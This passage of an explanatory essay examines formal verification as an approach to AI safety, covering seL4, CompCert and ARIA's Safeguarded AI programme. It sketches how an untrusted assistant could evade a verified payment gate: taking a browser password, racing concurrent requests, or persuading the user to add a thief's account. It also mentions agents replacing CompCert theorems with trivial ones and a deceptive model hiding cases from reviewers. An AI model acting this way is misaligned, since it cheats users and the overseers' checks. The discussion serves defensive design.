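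Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should optimise. But a developer who trains a model on examples of good behaviour doesn't claim a guarantee, and so can accept an imprecise target. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which Dalrymple wrote in 2023, predicts that in the long term people will build auditable models of everything underlying human flourishing. Nothing close to such a model exists.

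### Finding a small part that controls it

On a computer running seL4, every program has to go through the kernel to reach memory that isn't its own. Nobody has found a comparable part inside a large neural network, one that contains the network's aims and controls everything else. Developers could try to build AI differently. Muehlhauser mentions a layered agent in which only the top layer would be suitable for proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and replace the trained network with ordinary code that does the same job. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that after training, ordinary code could run just as efficiently.

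Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small demonstration in which a network learned to add numbers. An automatic tool turned what the network had learned into a Python program, and the researchers used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly. But addition has a short, well-known algorithm, and nobody knows whether a short, readable program could translate languages or write software as well as a trained network does.

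Commercial pressure also works against this approach. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a participant expected the fastest route to highly capable AI to be a patchwork of machine-learning methods, very different from what someone would design with safety in mind. Leading systems do now depend on large trained networks, which nobody designed to be formally verified. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI that writes verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks using verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

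The alternative is to leave the network as it is and control its actions, as the payment gate does. This works if the actions that matter go through a few known channels. It works badly for advice, because people act on the advice themselves, outside those channels. For example, an assistant could persuade the user to pay a stranger even if the gate stops it from making the payment itself.

There may also be too many channels to check. In the terrorist example, the DNA check helps only if every laboratory they could use runs it. seL4 controls a single computer, but no part of the world economy controls everything an AI system might do. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a worldwide standard that would stop powerful hardware from running unproved code. So even if each checker is small, the system of factories, laws and inspections around it would be enormous.

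### Proving that part

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove an advanced AI will keep its original goal, except for designs that would need an impossible amount of computing power. His objection concerns proofs about the AI system itself, so it doesn't apply to a gate with a few hundred lines of code. Such a gate is far smaller than the kernel that two researchers and their AI agents verified in 102 days.

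Muehlhauser also points out that proofs can be wrong. In 2007, researchers published a digital signature method with a proof of its security, and two years later others broke it. The proof was only four pages long, but it contained an error nobody had noticed. A proof assistant would very probably have rejected the faulty step.

A small part is harder to verify if it includes physical devices. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that its software could not have certain faults. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to programming. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%. Self-driving cars also use formal methods, but they don't come with a proof that they won't crash.

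Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a customer of an online service can't inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering, though these would not reveal a back door built in from the start. The known flaws in seL4's verified versions were at the boundary with the hardware, so this problem will probably remain after the software proofs are finished.

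### Checking what an untrusted model proposes

The payment assistant could try to get round the gate by looking for the bank password in the user's browser. It could also send two requests at once, for 40 euros each, when the gate has already spent 150. If the gate handled them at the same time, both could pass before it updated its record, bringing the total to 230 euros. Designers can prevent these attacks by isolating the password and making the gate handle one request at a time.

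The assistant could also write to the user, "Your landlord has a new bank account. Please add it to the list." If the user believes this and adds the account, the gate will pay a thief, and the proof will still hold, because it is about whatever list the user has chosen. No proof about the gate can prevent this, although a rule that new recipients must wait three days would give the user time to call the landlord.

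For tasks more complicated than a payment, the model could attach a proof to each proposal, as with the tool calls that the Airlock checks. Dalrymple argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

The checker still needs a specification, and a model that keeps whichever proposal passes will tend to find gaps in that specification, even without any bad intention. For example, agents replaced CompCert's theorems with trivial ones, though they had no reason to deceive anyone.

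If nobody can write a specification, developers may use a second AI model to judge whether the user would want a proposal, but this judge makes mistakes. Suppose it mistakenly approves one harmful proposal in 1,000. A model that submits 3,000 independent harmful proposals then gets at least one through with a probability of 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A model that can exploit the judge's weaknesses would need far fewer attempts. A correct proof checker rejects every invalid proof, however many the model submits.

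The household will also be tempted to switch off a very strict checker if the assistant often fails to prove that harmless actions are safe.

AI could help people write and criticise specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could find cases where two proposed specifications give different answers, so that people can decide which they prefer. Even an imperfect model would be useful for this, since people can examine each case themselves. But a deceptive model could leave out the cases that matter, and the proof checker would not detect the omission. So the method needs a model that is already somewhat aligned, for the step that people are least able to check.

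### What Safeguarded AI has changed

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI operating under mathematical guarantees could do valuable work in areas such as energy. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, a verified system that controls what the AI can do.

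By 2026 ARIA had changed much of this plan. In late 2025 it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities. It moved the £18 million reserved for this work to tools for modelling and proof. According to the programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems and moved its main applications to cybersecurity.

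Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director, wrote in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann now wants to make society more resilient by verifying important software and hardware. ARIA also says that rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. This weakens the case for gatekeepers in particular, because a gatekeeper can't restrain a model that anyone can run without it.

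The programme's results so far are mostly preparatory. The project ARIA highlights is about the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library and mathematical models of supply processes, and identified promising uses for AI, which it is now working with companies to build and test. ARIA is also funding an open-source toolkit for AI agents that produce proofs, and in 2026 it invited teams to build and verify critical software or to attack it. In late 2025, Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations and water systems.

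These changes bring Safeguarded AI closer to the seL4 and CompCert projects, which verified ordinary software against a precise specification. Ammann cites the helicopter project as evidence that this can work. As AI takes over the proofs, she expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which part of the toolkit is meant to help people examine. She lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, which affects how much of the work AI can do.

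### How long alignment might take

The first attempts to verify a kernel came more than thirty years before seL4's proof, and the first proof of a tiny compiler came about forty years before CompCert. Both programs have spread slowly since. If alignment took as long, counting from MIRI's 2013 essay, the first success would come between the mid-2040s and the mid-2050s, and wide use would come later.

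This is weak evidence. There are only two cases, and both are well known because they succeeded. Work was also not continuous over those decades, and the seL4 project took only about four years. Effort on the scale of either project is available for alignment. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute had £27 million in February 2026 for about 60 research projects. If a person-year costs £150,000, this pays for 180 person-years, about eight times what seL4 and its first proof took. Each project would get about three person-years, as much as CompCert had needed by 2009.

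Alignment could still take much longer, because more effort doesn't help if nobody knows what to prove. The seL4 team had a specification and a kernel designed for its proof, whereas AI developers have neither a specification of alignment nor a network designed for verification. seL4's developers could also fix flaws found years after a release, but a mistake in the specification of a very powerful AI system might do irreversible harm before anyone noticed it.

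There are also reasons to expect faster progress. AI now writes proofs that would once have taken experts years. A gate around an AI system can be much smaller than a kernel, and it can be useful without solving alignment. It needs no new proof when the household replaces its assistant with a newer model, as long as the new model can act only through the gate. A proof about the network's weights would have to be repeated for every new version. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that developers could save effort by using the same specifications and tools for many AI systems.

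Researchers can sometimes also work on a danger before it arrives. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* gives the example of covert channels, which computer scientists studied successfully decades before anyone saw them used in practice. Alignment may not need proof. If training, testing and monitoring turn out to be enough, the history of verified software provides little evidence about when alignment will succeed.

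Slow adoption might be a bigger problem for AI than it has been for kernels. A company that chooses an unverified kernel mostly puts itself and its customers at risk, but a dangerous AI system could harm people who have never used it. Regulation could speed up adoption. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls for a ban on highly capable AI that lacks at least a numerical limit on its risk, comparable to the rules for new medicines. seL4's slow spread suggests that most companies won't adopt verified parts just because a proof exists, but it doesn't show how quickly they would if the law demanded it, because nobody required seL4's potential users to adopt it.
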